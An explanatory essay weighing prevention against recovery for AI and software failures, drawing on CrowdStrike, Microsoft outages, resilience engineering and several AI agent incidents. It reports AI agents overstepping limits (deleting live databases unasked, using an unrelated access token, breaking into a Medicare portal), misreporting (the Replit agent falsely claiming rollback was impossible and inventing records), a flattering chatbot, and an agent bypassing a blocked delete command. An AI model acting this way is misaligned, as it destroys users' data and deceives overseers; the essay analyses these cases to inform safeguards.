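A staged rollout catches a fault only if somebody is measuring the thing that goes wrong. OpenAI's trial of the model with a small group was close to a staged rollout, and it failed because people tend to like flattery, so the fault counted as a success in the ratings. If OpenAI had spent another month testing on the same group with the same measures, it would probably have launched the model anyway.

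OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. Most of these measures are preventive, and none would make the next rollback faster. The rollback also removed the withdrawn version's improvements to memory and its more recent information.

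The rollback also did nothing for people who had already acted on the model's advice, including anyone who had made an impulsive decision with its encouragement. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update in a paper prompted by a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

An organisation that rents a model can't roll it back by itself. It depends on the provider to keep the old version and to let customers stay on it. The organisation can ask for both in its contract.

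### Seventy-eight minutes and 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of July 2024 much faster than OpenAI withdrew its model, but this helped the affected customers far less.

CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs deep inside Windows and loads early in start-up. It watches for suspicious behaviour by matching the computer's activity against patterns that CrowdStrike sends out as new threats appear. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields in February 2024, but the code supplied only 20 values to match against them. Every test, and the first four patterns that customers received, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it.

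On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in that field. The automatic checker also assumed there were 21 values, so it passed the pattern. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist, which crashed Windows because the sensor runs so deep in the system. The fault had been dormant for nearly five months.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the faulty update's release time as 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal as 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that connected after 05:27 received a good file and had no trouble. The withdrawal often came too late for computers that had already crashed, because many kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a workaround for these machines, and technicians had to repair many of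 them by hand.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for the sensor program itself. Its own staff received each new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the patterns, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code and had designed for speed.

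If the company had sent the July pattern to 1% of machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed, less than twice the 45,000 that one Boston hospital group lost that day. At 15 minutes per repair, technicians would have needed about 21,000 hours to fix them, compared with 2.1 million hours for the 8.5 million machines that did crash. CrowdStrike could have detected the problem from this small first group by counting the machines that stopped reporting to it. A chatbot that flatters its users keeps running, so its developer can't detect the problem this way.

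Trying a new pattern on 1% of customers first leaves the other 99% without it in the meantime, and an hour's delay may matter if an attack is already spreading. On 19 July a delay probably would not have mattered, because the new patterns were meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for patterns, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to receive them.

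### Getting deleted data back

AI agents have deleted live databases in several well-documented cases. The best known involved PocketOS, a small provider of booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it ran into mismatched login details.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder, writes that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. In an unrelated file, it found an access token (a stored password for software) that Crane had kept for managing web addresses, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database in nine seconds. It also deleted the routine backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

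The next morning, customers came to collect their cars from rental offices that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the offices rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane published this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The post had more than 6.8 million views, and many people read nothing else about the case, so reports of it conflict. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway now both say the data is back, and that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim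 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS was therefore without its live data for roughly two days but seems to have recovered all of it.

Railway had kept separate copies at another site for events such as a data-centre failure, but the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The restoration took half an hour, but finding out that it was possible took most of the two days. If Crane could have phoned someone on Friday afternoon who knew about those copies, the rental offices would probably have had their bookings on Saturday morning.

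DataTalks.Club, a site that runs free data courses, had a similar escape. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, gives a detailed timeline. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud equipment according to a file listing what exists. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing equipment.

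Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began to create everything again. He stopped Terraform and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new list with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed running Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command destroyed the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

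Amazon, which hosted the site, had kept a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill and got a reply in 40 minutes. About 24 hours after the deletion, he had the database back, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, an AI coding service, when its agent deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and Fortune reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes at the time. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked, he says in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent had also been inventing data and reports, including a 4,000-record database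 of fictional people. A restored database can still contain false records if the agent added them before the backup was made.

In all three cases a usable copy existed, but the owner had reason to think that it did not. Lemkin was the worst placed, because his information came from the system that had caused the damage. When an agent reports its own mistake, the owner should check the backups rather than rely on the report. *Remediation*, an essay by the engineer Vanlightly that starts from the Replit case, calls Lemkin lucky to have gone against the advice. It also describes a case a few days later in which Google's Gemini agent deleted a user's files.

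Other owners have had no copy to restore. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes how the Swedish version of *The Challenge* lost a finished season. The backup system had failed, so the producers have to edit the whole season again from the raw footage. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the season, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", so the agent's role is uncertain.

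Railway's offsite copies do not cover every kind of loss either. A customer who runs a children's science business lost bookings and financial records to a command inside the database. Posting as docrocket-mad in the Railway support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, who had read about PocketOS, asked for the same recovery. A reply explained that those safeguards apply when somebody deletes the storage itself. Here the storage was intact, and a valid command had deleted the data in it. The customer closed the thread while still trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

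These cases can't show how often agents delete data, or how often it is recovered. Owners who recover everything have a reason to publicise it, while companies that lose data permanently may prefer not to report it.

### What to build before letting an agent near live data

The cases point to a few measures, which differ in whether they stop a failure or limit its harm.

| Measure | Effect when an agent makes a mistake | Prevention or recovery |
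|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent has no access to the live data, or can read it but not delete it | Prevention |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays available for a set period | Both |
| Backups that the agent cannot reach | A copy survives even if the agent deletes everything it can | Recovery |
| Tested restores | Staff know that the copy works and how long it takes to load | Recovery |
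| Staged rollout | A faulty change affects a small group before anyone else | Both |

A token with limited permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane created his token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases. He says Railway had no way to create a narrower one. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process made it easy to choose the broadest. Either way, an organisation should test what a token can do before leaving it where an agent can find it.

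Written instructions are a much weaker form of prevention. Agents violated both PocketOS's rules against destructive commands and Lemkin's freeze. Blocking particular commands is only somewhat better. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a post about someone who had blocked OpenAI's Codex agent from using a delete command, so the agent wrote a short program that deleted the files instead. The story is second-hand, but it supports his view that an agent working on a test system should have no way to reach the live one.

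Grigorev has not gone quite that far. After the deletion, he changed the agent's role so that it prepares a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project. But he keeps both projects in one Amazon account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person, and he accepts that this leaves the live system less isolated than it could be.

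He made larger changes to his backups. He now exports copies to storage independent of both the database and Terraform, and has switched on two settings that block accidental deletion. Every night at about 3 a.m., an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup, checks it with a simple query, then shuts it down and keeps it until the next night. Building the copy takes 20 to 30 minutes, so a year of daily tests uses about 150 hours of computing. The copy also gives him a recent replacement to start if the live database fails.

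Restoring even a good backup loses whatever people have entered since it was made. Grigorev's backup ran at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so restoring that copy alone would lose about 21 hours of homework submissions. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to an hour at most but take more storage.

Delayed deletion is harder to classify as recovery or prevention. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume at once. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups. Undoing a deletion is recovery, but if the data is restored before any rental office opens, the delay has worked as prevention for the customers.

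The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice it. If an agent deletes a little-used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. A week's delay would cost more in storage but cover nearly every weekend and public holiday.

Staged rollout is also only partly preventive. It would not have fixed the missing 21st value in CrowdStrike's code, so the first 85,000 machines would still have crashed, but it would have prevented crashes on the other 8.4 million.

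A backup also has to be independent of the company that hosts the original. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Copies that Google kept in a second region did not protect the fund, which recovered from a backup held by another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). In May 2026, less than a month after Railway had rescued PocketOS, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline.

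### Making up for what an agent has already done

Restoring a backup can't undo an agent's action once its effects have spread beyond the organisation's own systems. What the organisation can still do depends on the action. A bank customer who receives a mistaken payment can send it back, and a refund can reverse a mistaken charge, though not necessarily the overdraft fee or missed rent it caused. A second email can correct the first if people read it before acting. A doctor may have an antidote for a wrong drug, or may only be able to watch the patient closely. If an agent emails somebody's medical history to a stranger, the clinic can warn the patient and ask the stranger to delete it, but it can't undo the disclosure.

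*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses real incidents to classify the ways organisations try to repair harm from AI. It notes that researchers have put much more effort into finding such harms than into studying what happens afterwards, including who starts the repair and whether it works. An organisation planning for this kind of failure therefore has little evidence to draw on.

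Stopping the agent quickly prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which would have been too slow to prevent a deletion that took nine seconds.

A log of every action makes mistakes much easier to repair. If the clinic with the faulty reminders has a record of what the agent sent and to whom, it can write to just the 40 affected patients. Without one, it may have to contact all 10,000, and most of them will wonder which of their appointments is wrong.

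Organisations can also delay actions that can't be undone, just as they can delay deletion. Suppose an agent at a shop approves 60 refunds an hour, and staff take three hours to notice that it has started approving the wrong ones. If the money leaves at once, the shop has 180 payments to chase. Holding each payment for two hours would cut that to 60, and holding each for four hours would leave none. With the four-hour hold, genuine customers would wait four hours longer, which few would mind.

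Some actions can't wait that long. A referral tool that finds a suspected cancer should pass the letter on immediately, and a false alarm there only takes up a doctor's time. Urgent actions that can also do lasting damage, such as changing a drug dose on a ward, are harder. The main safeguard for these is having a person approve the change first, which is prevention. But approval can fail, as it did when Grigorev saw the destroy command before it ran and allowed it because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. A nurse approving a new dose needs to see the old dose, the patient's weight and the reason for the change, and needs enough time to read them.

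## What is the case for putting recovery first?

Grigorev's mistaken approval is one example of prevention failing, and any other preventive measure can fail too. Some engineers and social scientists conclude that an organisation should pay for recovery capacity before it pays for more prevention. Their argument has four premises:

1. Complex systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. A prevention measure usually stops one cause of failure, while a fallback works whatever the cause.
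3. Prevention has side effects, and each further pound spent on it buys less.
4. Small failures teach people things that no forecast could.

### Anticipation and resilience

The best-known general version of this argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing danger) with resilience (learning from harm and recovering in better shape), and thought resilience was usually better.

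*Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, describes the conditions each strategy needs. Anticipation works if people know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it takes a large stock of general resources, such as money, knowledge and good communications, that people can use on unexpected problems.

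By this test, a clinic should try to prevent an AI agent from deleting its patient records, because the danger is obvious and limiting the agent's permissions is easy. It can't predict what will cause its AI supplier's next outage, so it needs resources that work in many situations. Staff who can sort letters, answer telephones and ring patients meet this need better than a contract with a second AI provider, which helps only when the first one fails.

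Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His preference for resilience depends on people surviving failures and learning from them. Whether a failure is survivable also depends on whose survival is meant, since a hospital will outlast a drug error that kills a patient and may become safer because of it.

The article's main evidence is that people live longer in richer countries, which have more resources to recover with. This is weak support for resilience, since much of the gain in life expectancy came from anticipation. According to the article's table, typhoid killed 26.7 in every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century and 0.1 by 1950, and cleaner drinking water was much of the reason. The Wildavskys could reply that a country has to be fairly rich to build waterworks.

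### Failures that nobody foresaw

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where several small faults combined in a way that the operators could not make sense of. He argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other so quickly, with so little slack, that nobody can stop the trouble from spreading. Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations dispute that such accidents are unavoidable.

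Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, made a similar case in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a list of 18 short points. He argued that complex systems always contain a changing mix of hidden flaws, and that a disaster happens only when several of them combine.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 fits this description. Many customers lost email and other Microsoft 365 services, including the Copilot AI assistant, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a "latent defect" in software on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email system.

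The defect had arrived in July with a fix for an earlier problem. Microsoft had released the fix gradually over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). On 12 November, some capacity was out of use for planned maintenance and traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the same gateways when American offices reached their busiest hours. Microsoft's report describes this combination as within normal limits, but it set off the defect.

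Microsoft had also tested the fix in its laboratories on older and weaker machines, because those usually fail first. But this defect did more damage on newer machines (The Straits Times, *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*, 2026).

*Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a personal essay by the risk consultant Epstein, gives a reason to expect failures like this. Epstein cites Herb Hecht's argument that in well-tested software, rare conditions cause most of the remaining failures, and that these failures are more severe than the rest. Testing removes the common problems first, so an organisation that is good at prevention should expect its remaining failures to be strange ones, for which it has no written procedure. Epstein believes this also applies to chemical plants and nuclear power stations, but offers no data from them.

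Many of the failures in earlier sections were much more ordinary. Clinical staff in Sweden had asked for a full-scale test that would probably have prevented their 96-hour breakdown. CrowdStrike's update made a program read a value that did not exist, which is a common programming error. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that some failures will always get past prevention. This is enough to show that every organisation needs some recovery capacity, but whether recovery should come first depends on how many failures get past prevention and how bad they are.

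Perrow did not recommend relying on recovery. He argued that people in a tightly coupled system have no time to improvise, so designers must build in slack and substitutes beforehand, and he wanted society to give up nuclear power. Sorting referral letters is loosely coupled, because a letter can usually wait an hour while somebody works out what to do. An AI agent with access to a live database is tightly coupled, as PocketOS found when it lost its data in nine seconds.

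### One fallback for many causes

American hospitals switched to paper when Oracle's engineers deleted their storage and when ransomware locked their computers, and New Zealand hospitals did the same when two network connections failed. Staff could switch without knowing the cause, whereas preventing the three failures would have taken three different measures. This is the best argument for recovery, although whether recovery or prevention is the better purchase also depends on what each costs and how often each cause occurs.

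Some preventive measures also cover many causes. An agent without permission to delete data can't delete it, whether it is confused, badly instructed or under a hacker's control. Staged rollout catches any fault that shows up in a small group of users. Fallbacks also have gaps. The lender whose model misjudged new customers had little use for a fallback until somebody noticed that the scores were wrong.

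The main objection is that a backup can share the fault. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems, and about 15 hours before the outage, Teams had switched automatically from one to the other. The switch worked as designed, but it added traffic to the gateways that also carry email. When the first servers jammed, Microsoft's systems sent their users to servers that were still working, but those had the same defect and jammed too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours. Email could not move to the other gateway system "for scale reasons", as quoted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

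Restoration was also slow. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible, as explaining that the usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update. Meanwhile, each restarted server failed again under the waiting traffic, because Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure.

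This objection applies strongly to backups inside the same system, but much less to a simple substitute outside it. On 12 November, people at some of Microsoft's customers kept working by telephone and on paper. An organisation that already has one automatic backup should probably spend its next pound on a different kind of fallback.

### When prevention causes the failure

After a hospital loses patient data, it usually tightens its security. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied how these changes affect heart attack patients, who need an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within minutes of arriving. They matched American government records of data breaches with quality measures for 3,025 hospitals between 2012 and 2016. Of these hospitals, 311 had a breach, according to *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30-day mortality rates, study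 finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The researchers compared how the quality measures changed at breached hospitals and at the others over the same period.

Patients at breached hospitals waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an ECG. Security Magazine reports that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by 23 to 36 for every 10,000 patients. The national rate had been falling by about 40 per 10,000 each year, so a breach offset more than half a year's improvement. The extra deaths kept rising for about three years before tapering off.

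Taken at face value, this effect would mean about one extra death over three years at a hospital that treats 100 such patients a year. The American ransomware attacks caused roughly one measured death for every two hospitals attacked, so tightening security could cause as many deaths as an attack.

There are good reasons for doubt, however. The researchers blamed security measures for the delays. That is plausible because, as *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* explains, many breaches involve theft, loss or improper disposal of records, which should not slow down an ECG, whereas an extra login might. But the study could not determine which changes caused the delays, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Study*. An earlier draft, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), framed the question around the breach itself. The results would also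 fit other consequences of a breach, such as managers spending time and money on lawyers.

The delay also looks too short to explain all the deaths. De Luca and colleagues (2004) studied heart attack patients whose blocked arteries doctors had reopened, and found that each half-hour of delay raised the risk of dying within a year by about 7.5%. On that basis, a 2.7-minute delay would raise the risk by less than 1%, but 36 extra deaths per 10,000, on top of the usual 1,400 or so, is a rise of about 2.6%. Either the new measures slowed down other parts of care too, or something else had gone wrong at these hospitals. The study of these hospitals is a reason to measure how long staff spend logging in, but it isn't enough to show that tighter security kills patients.

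The outages of November 2026 are more direct evidence that changes cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) report their causes.

| Date | Service that failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A defect in a fix from July |
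| 13 November | American air traffic network | New fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | No specific cause given |
| 17 November | An internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | No specific cause given |

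Four of the seven outages followed a fix, an upgrade, maintenance or an update, but not all of these were clearly preventive. The new cables were modernisation, and Apple did not explain the purpose of its update. The clearest example of prevention causing an outage is the NSA's. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after urgent patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also blamed patches for the banks' trouble. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

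AI has increased this risk by finding flaws faster than people can safely repair them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told Reuters that companies install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing.

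The same report gives some support for diminishing returns from patching. Of about 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363. An organisation that repairs those first gains much less from each later patch, while every patch may still break something. The gain is hard to judge in advance, though, because attackers can learn about a flaw by studying its published patch.

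News coverage also reports the patches that went wrong but not the attacks that patches prevented. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The November outages are therefore strong evidence for testing changes properly but weak evidence for making fewer of them. They also suggest a benefit of recovery that its advocates could stress more, which is that a company able to reverse a bad patch in ten minutes can risk installing patches sooner.

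Prevention has side effects, but so does recovery. Microsoft's automatic switching spread the failure from server to server, extra copies of medical records give thieves more places to steal them from, and doctors may find fewer adenomas on days when they practise without AI.

### What small failures teach

Cook argued that people need experience of failure to keep a system running without failures, because they have to recognise when it is near its limits. Bainbridge described operators who lacked that experience and lost their skills watching a machine that rarely failed. Grigorev benefited from experiencing failure, as he began testing his backups every night only after he had lost his database.

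People can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. The customer on Railway's forum had read about PocketOS and expected the same rescue, but that rescue had depended on a detail that was different in the customer's case. At King's College Hospital in London, tests of the downtime plan had missed many of the problems that appeared in a real outage. A hospital that copes well with a 90-minute shutdown at night has learned little about how it would cope in the third week of a ransomware attack, when cancelled scans have led to late diagnoses.

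The failures that teach these lessons also harm people. Wildavsky was writing about whole societies, where one company's mistake can improve an industry. A hospital that lets small failures happen so that staff can learn is using its patients without their consent. Drills and planned shutdowns provide some of the same experience at much lower risk, and organisations can learn from each other if companies such as Accurx and Railway publish what went wrong.

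### Safety-I and Safety-II

Safety researchers in the field of resilience engineering study how systems adapt to and recover from the unexpected, and they also look at what people learn from success. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel describes two ideas of safety. In Safety-I, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators look for the causes of accidents and remove them. In Safety-II, a system is safe if as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators who study only the failure ignore 9,999 successes. Hollnagel argues that people usually succeed because they adjust their work to conditions that the written procedure did not cover.

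Hollnagel's advice is useful for studying hospital downtime, because safety reports such as the 76 that Larsen's team found contain little about staff who coped well. Following it would mean also visiting the wards where a shutdown caused no trouble and finding out what the staff there did.

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a founder of the school, distinguished four meanings of resilience in a 2015 paper.

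| Meaning | Explanation | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | Community Health Systems restoring its records after five days |
| Robustness | Absorbing a disturbance that designers planned for | A read-only copy of records that survives a server failure |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching when events go beyond the plan | Surgeons doing operations that needed no blood first, while they waited for blood |
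| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt as conditions change over years | Training new nurses on paper as older ones retire |

Woods thought robustness and rebound were less useful meanings of resilience. Robustness covers only disturbances that somebody has already thought of, and a good rebound depends on abilities that people had before the disruption. On this view, a second AI provider counts as spending on robustness rather than recovery, because it does not help staff invent a way round a problem that nobody planned for. That takes experienced people with some time to spare, and organisations tend to cut them when they adopt AI to save money.

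Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's account of Safety-I largely misdescribes established practice. She points out that since the 1950s, safety engineers working on missiles and aircraft have analysed hazards and designed controls for them before any accident, rather than simply waiting for accidents and removing their causes.

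Leveson is probably right about aerospace, but Hollnagel's description fits hospitals better, since much of what they know about downtime comes from incident reports. Her criticism also weakens his account of the history more than his advice to study successful work, which may be useful even if good engineers were already doing it. If they were, though, there is less reason to treat recovery and prevention as rival schools.

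Resilience is also hard to measure. Epstein points out that nobody can observe it until after the impact, just as engineers strike a material to find out how far it springs back. But organisations can measure some of it beforehand. Grigorev knows how long his database takes to restore, and a clinic can count the letters its staff sort on a morning without AI. Resilience engineers most value the ability to improvise in an unforeseen crisis, but this is harder to measure, so managers have to fund it largely on trust.

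Prevention is also hard to evaluate when failures are rare. Suppose a new safety measure halves a hospital's rate of major failures from one in ten years to one in twenty. The hospital's chance of getting through the next decade without a major failure rises from 37% to 61%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the measure worked.

### Computers that expect to fail

David Patterson and other computer scientists made a more practical version of the argument in *Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), which proposed that engineers treat hardware faults, software bugs and human mistakes as facts to cope with. They had found that operator mistakes were a leading cause of failure in internet services, and even experienced operators keep making mistakes however good the software becomes.

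One of their proposals was an undo function for whole systems, which Brown and Patterson built for an email server. The function records everything users do. If an operator installs a faulty filter that deletes messages, the operator rewinds the server to just before the installation, repairs the filter, and replays the users' actions from the record. Restoring an ordinary nightly backup would lose the day's messages. Replay can still confuse users, because a message they have already read may vanish or change, so the server has to display an explanation.

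Google later turned tolerance of failure into a management rule, which its engineers describe in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A service has a target such as 99.9% availability, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget, or about 43 minutes of downtime over 30 days. The team may keep releasing changes until the budget is used up. Releases then stop, and the team works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

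The rule rewards fast recovery, because a team that needs 40 minutes to restore service can have one failure a month within its budget, while a team that needs five minutes can have eight. If the team counts failed requests instead of minutes, the rule also rewards staged rollout, since a fault that reaches 1% of users uses up the budget a hundredth as fast as one that reaches everyone. But the rule pushes a team towards prevention once it has failed too often, so it supports a balance more than putting recovery first. At this target, Scribe's 95 minutes in April would have used more than two months' budget, and Microsoft's outage would have used nearly three years' worth if it had affected every user throughout.

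Google's engineers found that an internal service called Chubby failed so rarely that other teams had built products that could not work without it. If Chubby has had no serious failure in a quarter, Google now shuts it down briefly on purpose, so that teams discover their dependence while somebody is ready to switch it back on. A clinic does much the same when it schedules a morning without its referral tool.

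An error budget suits services whose users can try again a few minutes later. It is a poor guide for an AI tool that suggests drug doses, because it treats failures as interchangeable, and one wrong dose may do more harm than a month of outages. It would also let the tool's developers take more risks in the last week of a month if the first three had gone well, which no hospital would want.

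## What is the case for putting prevention first?

One reason to put prevention first is that some harm, such as a death or the disclosure of a medical record, can't be undone. Recovery also can't start until somebody notices the failure, and by then an automated system may have done all its damage. Some safety researchers suspect that a good fallback makes managers careless about the main system. Prevention has also worked for decades in fields such as aviation. If all of this holds, an organisation should fund prevention first and spend whatever is left on recovery.

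### Harm that remains after the repair

In October 2020 a hacker emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and demanded money to keep their therapy notes private. The hacker had stolen the records of about 33,000 people. Vastaamo still had its own copies, so even perfect backups would not have helped the patients. The company went bankrupt within months. Smaller disclosures are common. Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's health and welfare benefits, reported 89 data breaches to the privacy regulator in 2024–25, up from 50 the year before, according to ANAO, the national auditor.

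The case for prevention is stronger when a failure harms outsiders, because they can't prepare a fallback the way a clinic can for the loss of its own AI tool. Hospitals that had never dealt with Synnovis still ran short of type O blood. Only the organisation running the system can protect outsiders, mostly by preventing the failure.

But irreversible harm doesn't always follow a failure immediately. The American ransomware deaths were among patients who were alive when the computers stopped, and better paper procedures might have saved some of them. Irreversibility is a reason to act before the harm occurs, but there may still be time to do that well after the failure. A wrong drug dose may reach a patient within minutes, while staff may have a week or more to find a cancer referral that an AI tool has put in the wrong pile.

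Irreversibility can also be a reason to keep a fallback. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that someone who expects to learn more later should be willing to pay to avoid an irreversible step. Suppose a clinic can save £60,000 a year by dismissing its two experienced letter sorters. The AI tool has a one in four chance of proving unreliable within a year, and rebuilding the team would then cost £300,000.

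- If the clinic dismisses them now, it saves £300,000 over five years if the tool works, and loses £240,000 if it doesn't. The expected saving is £165,000.
- If it waits a year and dismisses them only if the tool has worked, it saves £240,000 or nothing. The expected saving is £180,000.

Dismissing them now looks like a good decision if the only alternative is never to do so, but waiting is better.

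### A breach that nobody noticed

In June 2026, during internal training at OpenAI, an AI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts released to Australia's parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a website where Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

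| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 88 |

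Services Australia was responsible for only the last five of the 88 days, so answering the email instantly would have shortened the period by about 6%. OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs.

Restoring service would have repaired very little. Nobody had noticed an outage, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or seen patients' records. Closing the weakness would help prevent another breach, but the agent had already read the files. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament. Apologies and better safeguards may restore some trust.

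Restricting the agent or securing the portal could have prevented the breach. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), and the portal had a weakness that someone could have found and fixed.

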